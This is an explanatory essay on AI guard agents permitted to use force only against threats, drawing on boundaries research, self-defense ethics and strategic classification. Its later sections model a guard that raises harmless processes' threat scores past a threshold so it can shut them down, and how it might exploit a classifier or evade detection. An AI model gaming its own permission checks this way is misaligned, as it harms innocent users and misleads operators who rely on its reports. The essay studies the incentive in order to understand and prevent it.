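# Optimization pressure on an AI's learned category of threats

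## AI agents that may use force only against threats

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would let an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own, use force against others only to stop a threat. The agent would often identify threats with a classifier, a model that has learned from examples to sort cases into categories. Training and planning both push an agent toward whatever scores higher, even when the score is wrong. This push is called optimization pressure. If the agent gains something whenever it may use force, optimization pressure would push it to classify unclear cases as threats, whether or not its designers wanted that.

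The rule grew out of work on boundaries, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch began in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). Critch (2023) defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in physical or abstract space. The term covers cell membranes, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and national borders, but not arbitrary constraints or social norms. Something has a boundary if outside influence reaches its inside only through limited channels, so organisations and running programs have boundaries, as bodies do.

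Markov blankets offer one way to make this precise. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables between an inside and an outside such that, once the layer's state is known, the outside carries no further information about the inside. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin (2024) suggests measuring a violation by how much information gets through anyway. In a comment there, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) gave a related test, in which an action crosses a boundary if it makes the usual simplified model of that boundary predict less accurately. Ordinary speech does not cross a boundary under this test, because the model already allows for what people hear. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably does, because the model assumes that people can walk out into the street.

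Boundaries are attractive for AI safety because an agent can respect one without knowing what the party inside it wants. For example, an agent can leave a bacterium's membrane intact without knowing the bacterium's preferences. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, uses this to argue for a minimal standard. Specifying all of human values looks very hard, but the first powerful AI systems may need only the part that keeps people safe, and humanity could work out the rest once the most dangerous period is over. davidad's version of this hope, the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", is that there is some set of features of the world's future course that humans can understand, and that keeping all of them near zero makes survival very likely. Boundary violations are his leading candidate for those features.

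The standard is deliberately minimal. An AI that followed it would try to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, since a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary. By davidad's account, withholding a cure violates no boundary, and destroying someone's food supply almost certainly doesn't either. He would therefore add a handful of positive goals, such as clean water and food. One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post doubted that any reasonably precise definition could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. Another commenter pointed out that this conjecture came without a proof, but davidad himself concedes that the standard is weak against manipulation, which works through channels that people use every day.

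### The night watchman

In August 2022 tweets, collected in Lakin's 2023 post, davidad proposed a "night watchman", an AI powerful enough that no other AI could overrule it. It would only secure a baseline of safety for its citizens, human and possibly artificial. Everyone else could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep them from going to war. He added that everything would then depend on the watchman never suffering a robustness failure. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force to do so.

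davidad also gave the watchman a utility function, a rule that assigns each state of the world a number for the agent to maximise. Write *vᵢ* for the extent to which others violate citizen *i*'s boundaries, and *rᵢ* for how far that citizen falls short of baseline access to natural resources, with both at zero or above. Then one natural reading is

*U* = min over all citizens *i* of min(−*vᵢ*, −*rᵢ*).

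(The tweet would also fit a version that adds the two terms.) The best possible score is 0, which occurs when nobody suffers a violation and nobody goes short. Because the function takes a minimum, the watchman cannot make up for one citizen's injury by benefiting a thousand others.

Suppose an attacker is about to do 10 units of damage to a victim, and the watchman can prevent it by doing 3 units to the attacker. Standing by gives *U* = −10 and stepping in gives −3, so the watchman uses force. If the only way to stop the attack did 12 units of damage to the attacker, standing by would score higher. The function counts damage to the attacker in both cases. This fits davidad's February 2023 remark that a watchman able to threaten force credibly is necessary, but that perhaps all it should do is defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". Because *U* is a minimum, if one citizen is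 stuck at −10 and nothing can help, violations of up to 10 units against everyone else do not lower *U*.

The formula counts violations and does not mention threats. But a watchman that waited for violations to happen would usually arrive too late, so it has to act on a forecast of who is about to commit one, which amounts to a judgement about who is a threat.

Eric Neyman arrived at much the same idea independently. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes a superintelligence that major powers such as the United States and China would build together to keep the peace. If this watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia not to, and if the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. Neyman regards rival superintelligences as the biggest threat to the watchman's work and would have it prevent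 or audit their training. Neyman would also let it take part in the world economy to earn resources to improve itself. For unclear cases, Neyman suggests something like a court, or instructing the watchman to simulate what a chosen panel of people would agree on.

By 2026 davidad had moved away from the plan behind his own version. In a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination, in which every party with enough computing power to be dangerous would follow the same safe method or an equivalent. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, partly because China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment has weakened the case for a joint slowdown. He now expects rogue AI systems to exist alongside well-behaved ones, and hopes the well-behaved ones will form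 a coalition to defend against the rogue ones.

The British research agency ARIA, which backs the Safeguarded AI programme that davidad used to direct, has also changed course, and the programme's current aim is far from a global peacekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad attributed the first change to the speed of AI progress. His successor, Ammann, gave a second reason in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international consensus on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme, with davidad as technical adviser, now aims to produce an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to prove software and models correct, and it applies the tools to cybersecurity.

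Even the form of the old utility function fits poorly with davidad's current views. In a January 2026 conversation with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he called optimizing for single-dimensional measures of world-states "essentially, the root of all evil", and the night watchman's *U* is such a measure. He also now thinks that leading language models have learned what it means to be good, which would make a hand-built minimum less necessary. Gabriel Alfour, who debated him in *Dialogue* (2026), answered that neither humans nor models have found such a concept of good, and that the models still regularly lie.

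The problem of identifying threats remains even without a night watchman. A coalition of AI systems that defends against rogue ones still has to decide which ones are rogue. A much more limited security agent that can shut down other people's programs has to make the same kind of decision.

### Why the rule depends on the word "threat"

A flat prohibition on crossing anyone's boundary works for an agent that only has to be harmless, but not for one that has to protect third parties. If one person attacks another and the only way to stop it is to seize the attacker's arm, an agent under this prohibition has to stand by. A commenter on Lakin's post about formalizing safety made a version of this point, arguing that advertisers and rival states already have incentives to violate people's boundaries, so the concept of boundaries has to help protect people from anyone's violations as well as restrain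 the AI.

Some protection requires no force. *Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, 2024) gives the example of a sword piercing a cat. For this to happen, the sword has to exist, it has to collide with the cat, and the cat's defences have to fail. Preventing any one of these saves the cat. Encryption and vaccines work on the last condition by making the potential victim harder to hurt, and they need not cross anyone else's boundary. But Lakin also lists policing and weapons restrictions among the protections human societies already use. These do cross other people's boundaries, and a protector that had to give them up would be weak.

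An exception is therefore needed, here called a defense permission, which lets an agent cross another's boundary only to stop a threat. An AI agent that holds this permission is called a guard. In the discussion under Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a commenter objected that crossing a boundary is sometimes plainly right, and gave the killing of Hitler in 1940 as an example. Lakin wondered in reply whether the theory should simply minimize net violations, then noted with some distaste how close this comes to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Unlike a rule that minimizes net violations, a defense permission doesn't let the guard harm a harmless party even where the harm would reduce violations overall.

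The whole rule depends on what counts as a threat. A guard that shuts down a program has done its job if the program was attacking someone, but is itself the attacker if the program was harmless. This is true even if the means and the damage to the program's owner are the same in both cases. Calling a harmless party a threat therefore turns a prohibition on force into an authorisation. Too broad an idea of threat can also hurt the people the agent is protecting. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad describes an "overzealous boundary-protector" that stops a surgeon's blade at the skin of a patient who has agreed to surgery for a tumour.

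A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* asked Lakin to define a threat, and a "dangerous" collision, "in full generality". Lakin was not immediately sure how to define either. The commenter also worried that people would use the means of defense to strike inside someone else's boundary, as has happened with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared this worry but thought encryption and information security were an exception, since being able to protect a message doesn't enable anyone to attack. That seems right about encryption, but it does little to ease the worry about guards, whose means of defense is the power to cross boundaries.

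### Scores, thresholds and errors

Where nobody can write down a definition, engineers can collect examples instead. To build a threat classifier, people go through past cases and label each one, 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless party. The model receives a case as a set of measurements (for a computer program these might be the files it opens, the memory it takes up and the addresses it contacts) and returns a threat score *s* between 0 and 1. Training then compares the score with the label *y* and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the mismatch, over and over, across the whole collection. A common measure of the mismatch is the log loss:

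loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

If the model gives a real threat a score of 0.9, that adds about 0.11 to the loss. A score of 0.1 for the same threat adds about 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. After training, the model can score unlabelled cases. Its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the training cases and on whether people labelled those correctly.

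The designers pick a threshold *t*, and the defense permission applies whenever the score *s* ≥ *t*. A false positive is a harmless party at or above the threshold, against whom the guard may use force. A false negative is a real threat below the threshold, which the guard has to leave alone. With a given classifier, lowering the threshold can only reduce false negatives and increase false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Where to set it depends on how bad each error would be, which training can't determine. Some cases will also be unclear, either because their scores are near the threshold or because informed people would disagree about how to label them, such as a party that has the means to attack but has so far done nothing.

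### A guard on a shared computing cluster

One example is a computing cluster, a group of linked machines on which many parties run programs. Each running program, or process, has its own memory, which the operating system keeps other programs out of, so it has a boundary in Critch's sense. The operators install a guard to protect the cluster's users. It may shut down another party's process only if that process threatens a user, for instance by copying the user's private files. A threat classifier scores every process, and the guard may shut down those that score at or above the threshold.

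The guard also has jobs of its own, which the operators want done quickly. The machines have limited capacity, so these jobs run faster when the guard shuts other processes down. Neyman's watchman, too, could earn resources for itself while it held the power to stop its rivals. The guard's two roles can conflict even when nobody on the cluster is malicious. For example, a student's weather simulation that occupies a large share of the machines slows the guard's jobs down without attacking anyone.

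## What counts as a threat, and which cases stay unclear

Whether something counts as a threat depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it would come, how large it would be, whether anyone intends it, whether the party behind it is responsible, and what would have happened otherwise. In a plain attack, such as a program sending a user's private files to a thief, all of these considerations support calling it a threat. In other cases they conflict, and a threat classifier still has to combine them into one score.

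### The judgements inside the word

Probability matters because a defender acts on a forecast. Alexander, in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, classes the defense of oneself and of others as pre-emptive, since the defender uses force before the act it is meant to prevent. Philosophers have often set this uncertainty aside. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, assumes that the harm will certainly happen and leaves open the cases where it is only more or less probable. A guard rarely has that certainty. Even an exact probability would not settle whether force is justified. A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths and a certainty of one death have the same expected number of deaths, but someone who would allow lethal force to prevent the certain death might well refuse it against the 1 percent chance.

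The further off a harm is, the more time the threatening party has to change course and others have to find a gentler way to stop it. Force can also come too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes an adversary who has been poisoning a victim for weeks. The victim has already swallowed a lethal dose and no antidote exists, so harming the poisoner, however guilty, can no longer prevent the death.

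The size of a harm limits how much force someone may use to prevent it. If a victim could stop a slap only by using a flamethrower, they would have to accept the slap. Thomson thinks you may kill an attacker to save your life, your eyes or your legs, but not your wallet or hat. She leaves open whether the attacker's fault matters when you would lose a left foot. A score that measures only the probability of some violation ignores the size of the harm. It would rank a process that is certain to read one trivial file above a process with an even chance of deleting every user's data.

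Intention and danger can occur separately. A careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control intends no harm and may be about to kill someone. A prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger intends to look like a killer but endangers nobody, at least until the stranger responds with force.

Asking what would have happened otherwise can also fail as a test, though it seems the most objective of these. Suppose an attacker holds a victim down in a bathtub while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. The victim would still drown if any one helper stopped, so by a simple version of this test no helper is a threat. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it seems plausible that the victim is permitted to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

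### From the culpable attacker to the bystander

McMahan (1994) observes in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* that people are confident that killing in self-defense can be permissible but are unsure why. Much of the debate is about liability. A party is liable to a harm if, in the circumstances, it has no right against that harm.

Thomson works through a series of cases. In the first, a culpable attacker who has long hated you chases you across a meadow in a truck, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the truck with him in it. In the second, the driver is an innocent attacker, because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In the third, a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff above the deck where you are lying. The falling man will crush you and survive unless you shift your awning, which will send him to his death on the road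 below. He is an innocent threat, since he isn't doing anything.

Thomson thinks you may defend yourself in all three cases. In her view, the force is justified because each man will kill you unless you kill him. The second case shows that he need not be at fault, and the third that he need not be an aggressor. She considered calling all three men "threats" to your life instead, but rejected this because it explains nothing. If the falling man is not going to kill you, it is hard to say what makes him a threat in the same sense as the drivers.

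Thomson forbids killing in two further cases. In one, a villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that holds one person. A man is already on it, and if you rush across, you will topple him into the valley. In the other, a runaway trolley is heading for you, and you could turn it onto a track where a bystander is standing. Thomson also counts the man in your way on the bridge as a bystander, because she includes anyone who plays no causal part in your being in danger. She allows that someone with a minimal part might also count.

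Three accounts of liability differ on what makes a party liable. On the culpability account, only blameworthy parties are liable. On the responsibility account, which McMahan defends, a party is liable if it is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if it is blameless. On Thomson's causal account, it is enough that the party will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be killed. The table also includes the careful driver, who is liable on the responsibility account but not on the culpability account.

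| Party | Standard case | Liable on the culpability account? | On the responsibility account? | On Thomson's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable attacker | Enemy in the truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Careful driver | Car goes out of control | No | Yes, according to McMahan | Yes |
| Innocent attacker | Drugged driver | No | No | Yes |
| Innocent threat | Man falling from the cliff | No | No | Yes |
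| Person in the way | Man on the bridge | No | No | No, though critics doubt she can say so |
| Bystander | Person on the other track | No | No | No |

Critics of Thomson object that if a falling man can violate a right without doing anything, so can a falling stone. Her defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties they can break. Helen Frowe's objection seems harder to meet. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire is surely liable. If agency makes no difference to liability, someone who blocks it innocently must be liable too, which Thomson denies.

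McMahan avoids this result by appealing to fairness. The careful driver knew that driving carries a risk and chose to drive, so if somebody has to be harmed, it should be the driver. Michael Otsuka, who also defends the account, argues that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is, and should have the same protection. But suppose a terrorist has secretly rigged a stranger's phone so that the next call sets off a bomb. McMahan holds that the caller is not liable, because they had no reason to suspect anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the caller and the driver seem to differ only in degree, since each faced some tiny chance of killing someone. If so, even responsibility depends on a probability cut-off.

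In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped, then finds the murderer's innocent identical twin at the door and takes aim. The homeowner has good evidence and is not to blame, but on the responsibility account the homeowner is now the one liable to defensive force. A guard that acts on a convincing false positive is in much the same position.

Some philosophers agree with Thomson's verdict on the falling man for a different reason. They accept that he is not liable but say that people may give extra weight to their own lives, or to the lives of those close to them. This permission might not extend to strangers who step in. A guard is usually such a stranger, so it would have less freedom than the victim to harm innocent threats.

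Contributors are also hard to classify, because many of them never touch the victim. If one person makes arrows, another poisons them and a third shoots them, most people would probably call all three threats. A bank robber's lookout who immediately falls asleep contributes nothing, but some philosophers still hold him liable because he joined the robbery. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether someone is a threat.

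### Defining a threat by structure alone

One could try to avoid these disputes by defining a threat without moral terms, as whatever is about to cross a boundary. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) provides the main part of such a definition by defining a boundary in terms of information flow.

The world at time *t* has a complete state, and the next state depends only on the present one. Critch divides this state into an environment *E*, the inside of a living system *V* (the "viscera") and a layer between them, which has a passive part *P* and an active part *A*. The environment mainly controls *P*, which corresponds to perception. The viscera mainly control *A*, which corresponds to action. For a process on the computing cluster, *V* would be its private memory, *P* its incoming messages, *A* its outgoing messages and *E* everything else.

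With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Critch calls the layer an "approximate directed Markov blanket", because it has an inward and an outward channel and because real boundaries leak. He measures the inward leak, or infiltration, as

Infiltration = Agg over *t* of *I*((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

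*I* is conditional mutual information, here the number of bits that knowledge of the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next inner state and actions when its present state and perceptions are already known. Agg combines the values from different moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. If another program tosses a fair coin and writes the result directly into the process's memory, the result can't be predicted from the process or its messages, so this step adds one bit of infiltration. If the program sends the result as a message instead, *P* already contains it when the memory changes, and infiltration is zero.

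Critch then adds a decision rule, which takes the system's current *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for its next *V* and *A*. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. He defines a living system as one that makes decisions that keep this whole arrangement going, including the rule itself. He also uses the rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia (single-celled organisms) open up to exchange DNA, each crosses the other's boundary. But neither boundary is violated if each organism's own decision rule keeps operating and leads it to open.

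A structural definition could build on this by counting a party as a threat if there is a probability of at least *q* that, within time *T*, it will raise the infiltration of another party's boundary by more than *ε* above some baseline, without the other party's own decision rule having allowed the increase. This definition doesn't depend on intention or blame. It would count the falling man as a threat, as Thomson's account does, but not the man on the bridge, because his standing there sends nothing into anybody. Someone would still have to choose *q*, *T*, *ε* and the baseline, and decide what counts as allowing the increase.

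### Four hard cases

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked whether a virus violates the boundary of a cell it infects. Viruses generally don't break through the membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it takes in nutrients, and the commenter could not see how to distinguish viruses from nutrients without mentioning preferences. Both come through *P* when they enter. Lakin, in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), instead lists airborne viruses as leakage, because they affect people in ways people can't control or prevent.

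Critch's decision rule probably gives the best structural way to tell a virus from a nutrient, because the virus, unlike the nutrient, goes on to wreck the cell's decision rule. This test works well for a virus that kills the cell, but it is less clear for alcohol, which changes a drinker's decisions for an evening. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it becomes a violation, giving the examples of carbon dioxide in breath, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol. Such cases require a cut-off for the size of the dose, and a germ that might not infect anyone also requires a cut-off for probability.

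The surgeon's knife plainly crosses a boundary, so whether it counts as a threat depends on consent. davidad hopes that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", procedures for opening a boundary by agreement, will handle this case, but said in 2024 that he did not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. The paramecia example offers a starting point, since a patient who signs the consent form has opened the boundary by their own decision rule. But by that test, a patient who signs because the surgeon lied about the diagnosis has also opened it, and an unconscious patient in an emergency has not. Someone still has to specify what patients must know and who may decide for them. Replying to a critic under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin said that consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case but not in every case.

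Suppose a party lawfully buys all the food in a town's shops and destroys it. Nothing enters the residents' bodies, so infiltration doesn't rise, which fits davidad's verdict on destroying a food supply. Lakin suggested extending boundaries to cover property, but the commenter who had raised the case replied that the food belongs to a farmer rather than to the person who needs it. Here the farmer has been paid and has no complaint. In Critch's framework, a system also needs a hospitable enough environment to survive, and a town without food is not hospitable enough. But calling the purchase and destruction a threat requires a baseline. If the baseline is the shops' normal stock, the buyer has taken something from the residents, but if it is whatever they can obtain without anyone's help, the buyer has only declined to feed them.

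A party that blocks the sun raises the same problem on a larger scale. It reduces what reaches people's senses. Under davidad's test, pushing the boundary layer outside its normal operating conditions also counts as a crossing, so lethal cold might qualify. It is then unclear why freezing people should count but starving them should not. His night watchman's utility function, in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, handles both through a separate term for baseline access to natural resources. That term has to distinguish a solar shield that ruins harvests from an apartment block that shades a garden, and measuring information flow can't determine how much sunlight a person is entitled to.

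Any cut-off can miss harm that adds up from many small contributions. A commenter on Lakin's safety post imagined a billion AI systems that each add a harmless amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere but together make the planet uninhabitable. If each system stays below *ε*, nothing counts as a threat under the definition, much as with the helpers at the bathtub.

### Whether values come back in

Choices about consent, baselines and cut-offs depend on what people owe one another and how much risk they should have to accept. Deciding whose boundaries count is an earlier value judgment. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as infiltration across *human* Markov blankets, but the restriction to humans doesn't follow from the mathematics. A virus-infected bacterium also has a boundary, and few people would want a guard to defend it. In *What does davidad want from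 «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that he mainly means the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally, and above all of humans. A commenter there asked when a fetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one.

Defenders of the approach reply, among other things, that davidad never expected boundaries to cover all of safety, which is why he would add a few positive goals. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the approach needs a complete theory of human values, but defenders who give it concede that the approach needs some of those values.

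Critch replies in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that boundaries are easier to agree on than preferences, because different observers can measure the same information flow. He suspects that colonies of very different living systems would tend to converge on respecting boundaries, and that there is a theorem to this effect, though he labels this as speculation. Even if he is right, agreeing that a boundary exists doesn't settle how much shade or risk others may impose on the party inside it.

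The missing choices could also come from existing institutions. One commenter suggested building systems around the boundaries that local law already protects. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that the major powers bargain over the watchman's duties. These could include stopping extortion and premature claims to outer space, both of which can happen without crossing anyone's boundary. Neyman also accepts, with regret, that the bargain might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to join. An invasion clearly crosses a boundary, but whether the watchman treated this one as a threat would depend on the negotiation.

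Structure alone therefore cannot define a threat. It may still settle most of the clear cases, with people settling the rest through a limited number of explicit choices. A commenter on Lakin's safety post was more pessimistic and expected someone to prove that a condition on a boundary, if it ignores what is inside, will almost always be either too weak to protect the being inside or so strict that it harms that being. No proof appeared in the thread, but the emptied shops and the surgeon are examples of the two failures.

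### What learning from examples adds

A threat classifier still depends on all these choices, even though nobody has to write down *ε* or a baseline. The people who label the examples make the choices case by case, and the way the model generalizes determines the result in cases the examples don't cover.

Suppose the cluster's operators train a classifier on one measurement, the number of other users' files that a process tries to open in an hour. The count is 5 or lower in every harmless example and 500 or higher in every threat. These examples show clearly what a typical case of each kind looks like, but any cutoff between 5 and 500 fits them perfectly, so they don't determine how to classify a new search tool that tries to open 400.

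The model will score it anyway. Take a common S-shaped form for the score,

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*))),

where *x* is the number of files, *m* is the midpoint (here 252.5) and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. With *k* = 0.02, the search tool scores about 0.95. With *k* = 0.05 it scores about 0.999. Since every example is on the correct side of the midpoint, a steeper curve always lowers the log loss, so further training tends to increase *k*. The model becomes more confident about the search tool without having seen anything like it. A case can therefore be unclear to informed people and still score far from the threshold.

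More measurements widen the gap. Suppose the threats in the training data all open many files and send large amounts of data out of the cluster, while the harmless processes do neither. A model could learn to rely on the first measurement, the second or both, and would be right on every example. If someone then installs a backup program that opens thousands of files but sends nothing out, a model that relies on the first measurement would classify it as a threat, while one that relies on the second would classify it as harmless. Chance differences in training may determine which model the operators get. Twenty yes-or-no measurements allow 1,048,576 combinations, and 10,000 labelled cases can cover less than 1 percent of them. Many combinations never occur, and a good model generalises sensibly across many others, but the training data offer the least guidance on the unusual ones.

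More labels help only if the labellers agree. If six out of ten labellers call a certain kind of case a threat, the score that minimises log loss is 0.6. The score is also 0.6 when everyone agrees on what "threat" means but an attack follows only 60 percent of the time. The same score therefore represents moral disagreement in the first case and factual uncertainty in the second, and with a threshold of 0.5 the guard may use force in both. More evidence about the party could resolve the second case, but it wouldn't settle whether the guard may harm an innocent threat, like the man falling from the cliff.

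## Why an agent gains by pushing unclear cases over the line

A threshold turns a gradual score into a yes-or-no permission. If the operators of the computing cluster set theirs at 0.8, the guard may shut down a process that scores 0.80 but may not touch one that scores 0.79, although the evidence about the two is almost the same. If the guard gains from a shutdown, raising a score from 0.79 to 0.80 gets it the whole gain.

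### The jump at the threshold

Write *G* for what the guard gains by shutting down one process, such as the time this saves on its own jobs, and *t* for the threshold. Before any costs, a process with threat score *s* is worth

0 to the guard if *s* < *t*, and *G* if *s* ≥ *t*.

The guard gains from raising a score only if the score crosses the threshold, so it gains nothing by raising one from 0.60 to 0.79 or from 0.85 to 0.95.

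The guard can often take that step at some cost. It might run extra scans on a process, or measure it during its busiest hour. It might also search for errors in the classifier, or provoke the process into looking hostile. In the simplest model, raising a score by *d* costs *k* × *d*. For a process that falls short of the threshold by *d*, the guard comes out ahead if

*kd* < *G*, or equivalently *d* < *G*/*k*.

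A guard that maximises its net gain therefore raises the score of every process within *G*/*k* of the threshold *t* and leaves the others alone. It stops at *t* because raising a score further would reduce its net gain.

When *G* = 1 and *k* = 10, the guard has a reason to push a process only because its gain jumps at the line. If it lifts a process's score from 0.75 to 0.80, it loses 0.5 and gains 1. If the gain instead rose in proportion to the score, the guard would still lose 0.5 from the same lift but would gain only 0.05.

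Real costs are probably more complicated. If every attempt also has a fixed cost *c*, the guard's reach shrinks to (*G* − *c*)/*k*. If an attempt works only with probability *q*, it is worthwhile when *qG* > *kd*, which still favours the cases closest to the threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), which models people who want a favourable decision from a classifier, has a similar result. In every type of equilibrium it finds, people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which might fail, over improvement, which would certainly work but has a higher cost.

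### A thousand processes on the cluster

Suppose the cluster runs 1,000 processes, of which 20 are hostile. Before the guard does anything to influence them, their scores are as follows.

| Threat score | Harmless processes | Hostile processes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Above 0.9 | 1 | 12 |

Only 2 of the 17 processes that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 are hostile, so these scores are not probabilities. This could happen if threats were much more common in the training examples than they are in the cluster.

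With a threshold of 0.8 and no pressure on the scores, the classifier flags 23 processes, of which 18 are hostile and five are false positives. It misses two attackers. With *k* = 10 and *G* = 1, the guard can raise a score by up to 0.1 and still gain, so it pushes all 17 processes that score between 0.7 and 0.8 over the threshold. With *G* = 2, it also pushes over the 20 that score between 0.6 and 0.7.

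| Gain per shutdown | Lowest score worth pushing | Flagged | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | – | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| *G* = 1 | 0.7 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| *G* = 2 | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| *G* = 3 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The damage grows faster than the gain because harmless processes become more common further down the scale. Going from *G* = 2 to *G* = 3 adds 40 false positives and catches no additional threats.

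Operators who looked only at the share of attacks stopped and at overall accuracy might well think the guard had improved. At *G* = 1 the guard catches both of the attackers it would otherwise have missed, so the share of attacks it stops rises from 90 to 100 percent. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.3 to 98 percent, because the 900 clearly harmless processes dominate the average.

Some operators might accept 15 extra false positives to stop two more attacks, but they could lower the threshold to 0.7 themselves. The guard's choice depends on *G* and *k*, neither of which measures how bad an attack is or how much a wrongful shutdown harms the process's owner.

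### Strategic classification, with the roles changed

Computer scientists already study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that labels each input +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Contestant knows the classifier and may change an input before Jury classifies it, at a cost that depends on the change. Jury wants its labels to be correct for the original inputs, while Contestant wants its inputs accepted at a low cost.

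Contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it changes a rejected input only if some accepted alternative costs less than 2. This is the guard's rule with *G* = 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school counts books when it decides whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books nobody will read.

In that game, the party being judged pushes its own score, whereas on the cluster the guard pushes the scores of the processes it judges. The parents in the example have to guess or find out what the school measures, but the guard runs the classifier all day and may also choose what to measure and when. A parent's gaming helps their own child, while the guard's gaming harms the owner of a process, who may not know that the process is being scored. An owner who knew would try to push the score down.

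*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the risk of getting caught by letting the institution check claims as well as choose the classifier. With linear costs, the total cost of faking a feature is the cost of closing the gap plus the expected penalty. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if caught. If checks catch 5 percent of fakes, the total cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If they catch 40 percent, the total rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

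The same calculation applies to the guard. If someone detects a push with probability *p* and the guard then loses *F*, it pushes when *kd* + *pF* < *G*. With *G* = 1, *k* = 10, *F* = 2 and *p* = 0.25, the risk of detection lowers the limit on *d* from 0.1 to 0.05. An applicant who would no longer gain by faking can still qualify honestly, but the guard has no honest way to turn a weather simulation into a threat. If it would not gain by pushing the score, it has to leave the simulation running.

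### Three conditions

The incentive depends on three premises:

1. The guard gains when the defense permission applies.
2. The guard can influence the threat score at a cost it can afford.
3. The guard does not bear the cost of false positives.

If all three conditions hold, the guard gains by pushing harmless processes over the threshold, at least those within reach. Removing any one condition removes this incentive.

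If the guard gains nothing from permission, *G* is zero and so is its reach. Giving the guard no jobs of its own isn't enough to ensure this, because credit for stopping attacks is also a gain. Suppose a guard earns 10 for each attack it stops and nothing for shutting down a harmless process. Two of the 17 processes between 0.7 and 0.8 are hostile, so if the guard can't tell which, shutting one down is worth about 1.18 on average. That is more than the guard loses by pushing any of them. A guard rewarded only for stopping attacks would also push all 17 over the line, as long as it isn't penalized for mistakes.

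The guard's motive matters further down the scale. Between 0.6 and 0.7 there are no attackers, so a guard that knows this and wants only to stop attacks would leave those processes alone, while one that wants their computing capacity would shut them down. But if the operators can't check which processes were hostile and they give credit for every shutdown, both guards have the same incentive.

An agent's motive to change a score is separate from its ability to do so. A guard that badly wants permission but can't affect the score has an infinite *k* and zero reach. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) considers how a main AI system might exploit a helper model that people use to train or check it. The paper rates the main system's ability and incentive separately, and calls these ratings subjective. When the helper supplies the training reward, ability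 is rated medium and incentive high. When the helper only audits the main system, ability is rated low and incentive medium. A guard's incentive to exploit a threat classifier is probably near the high end, because the classifier's output directly unlocks something the guard gains from.

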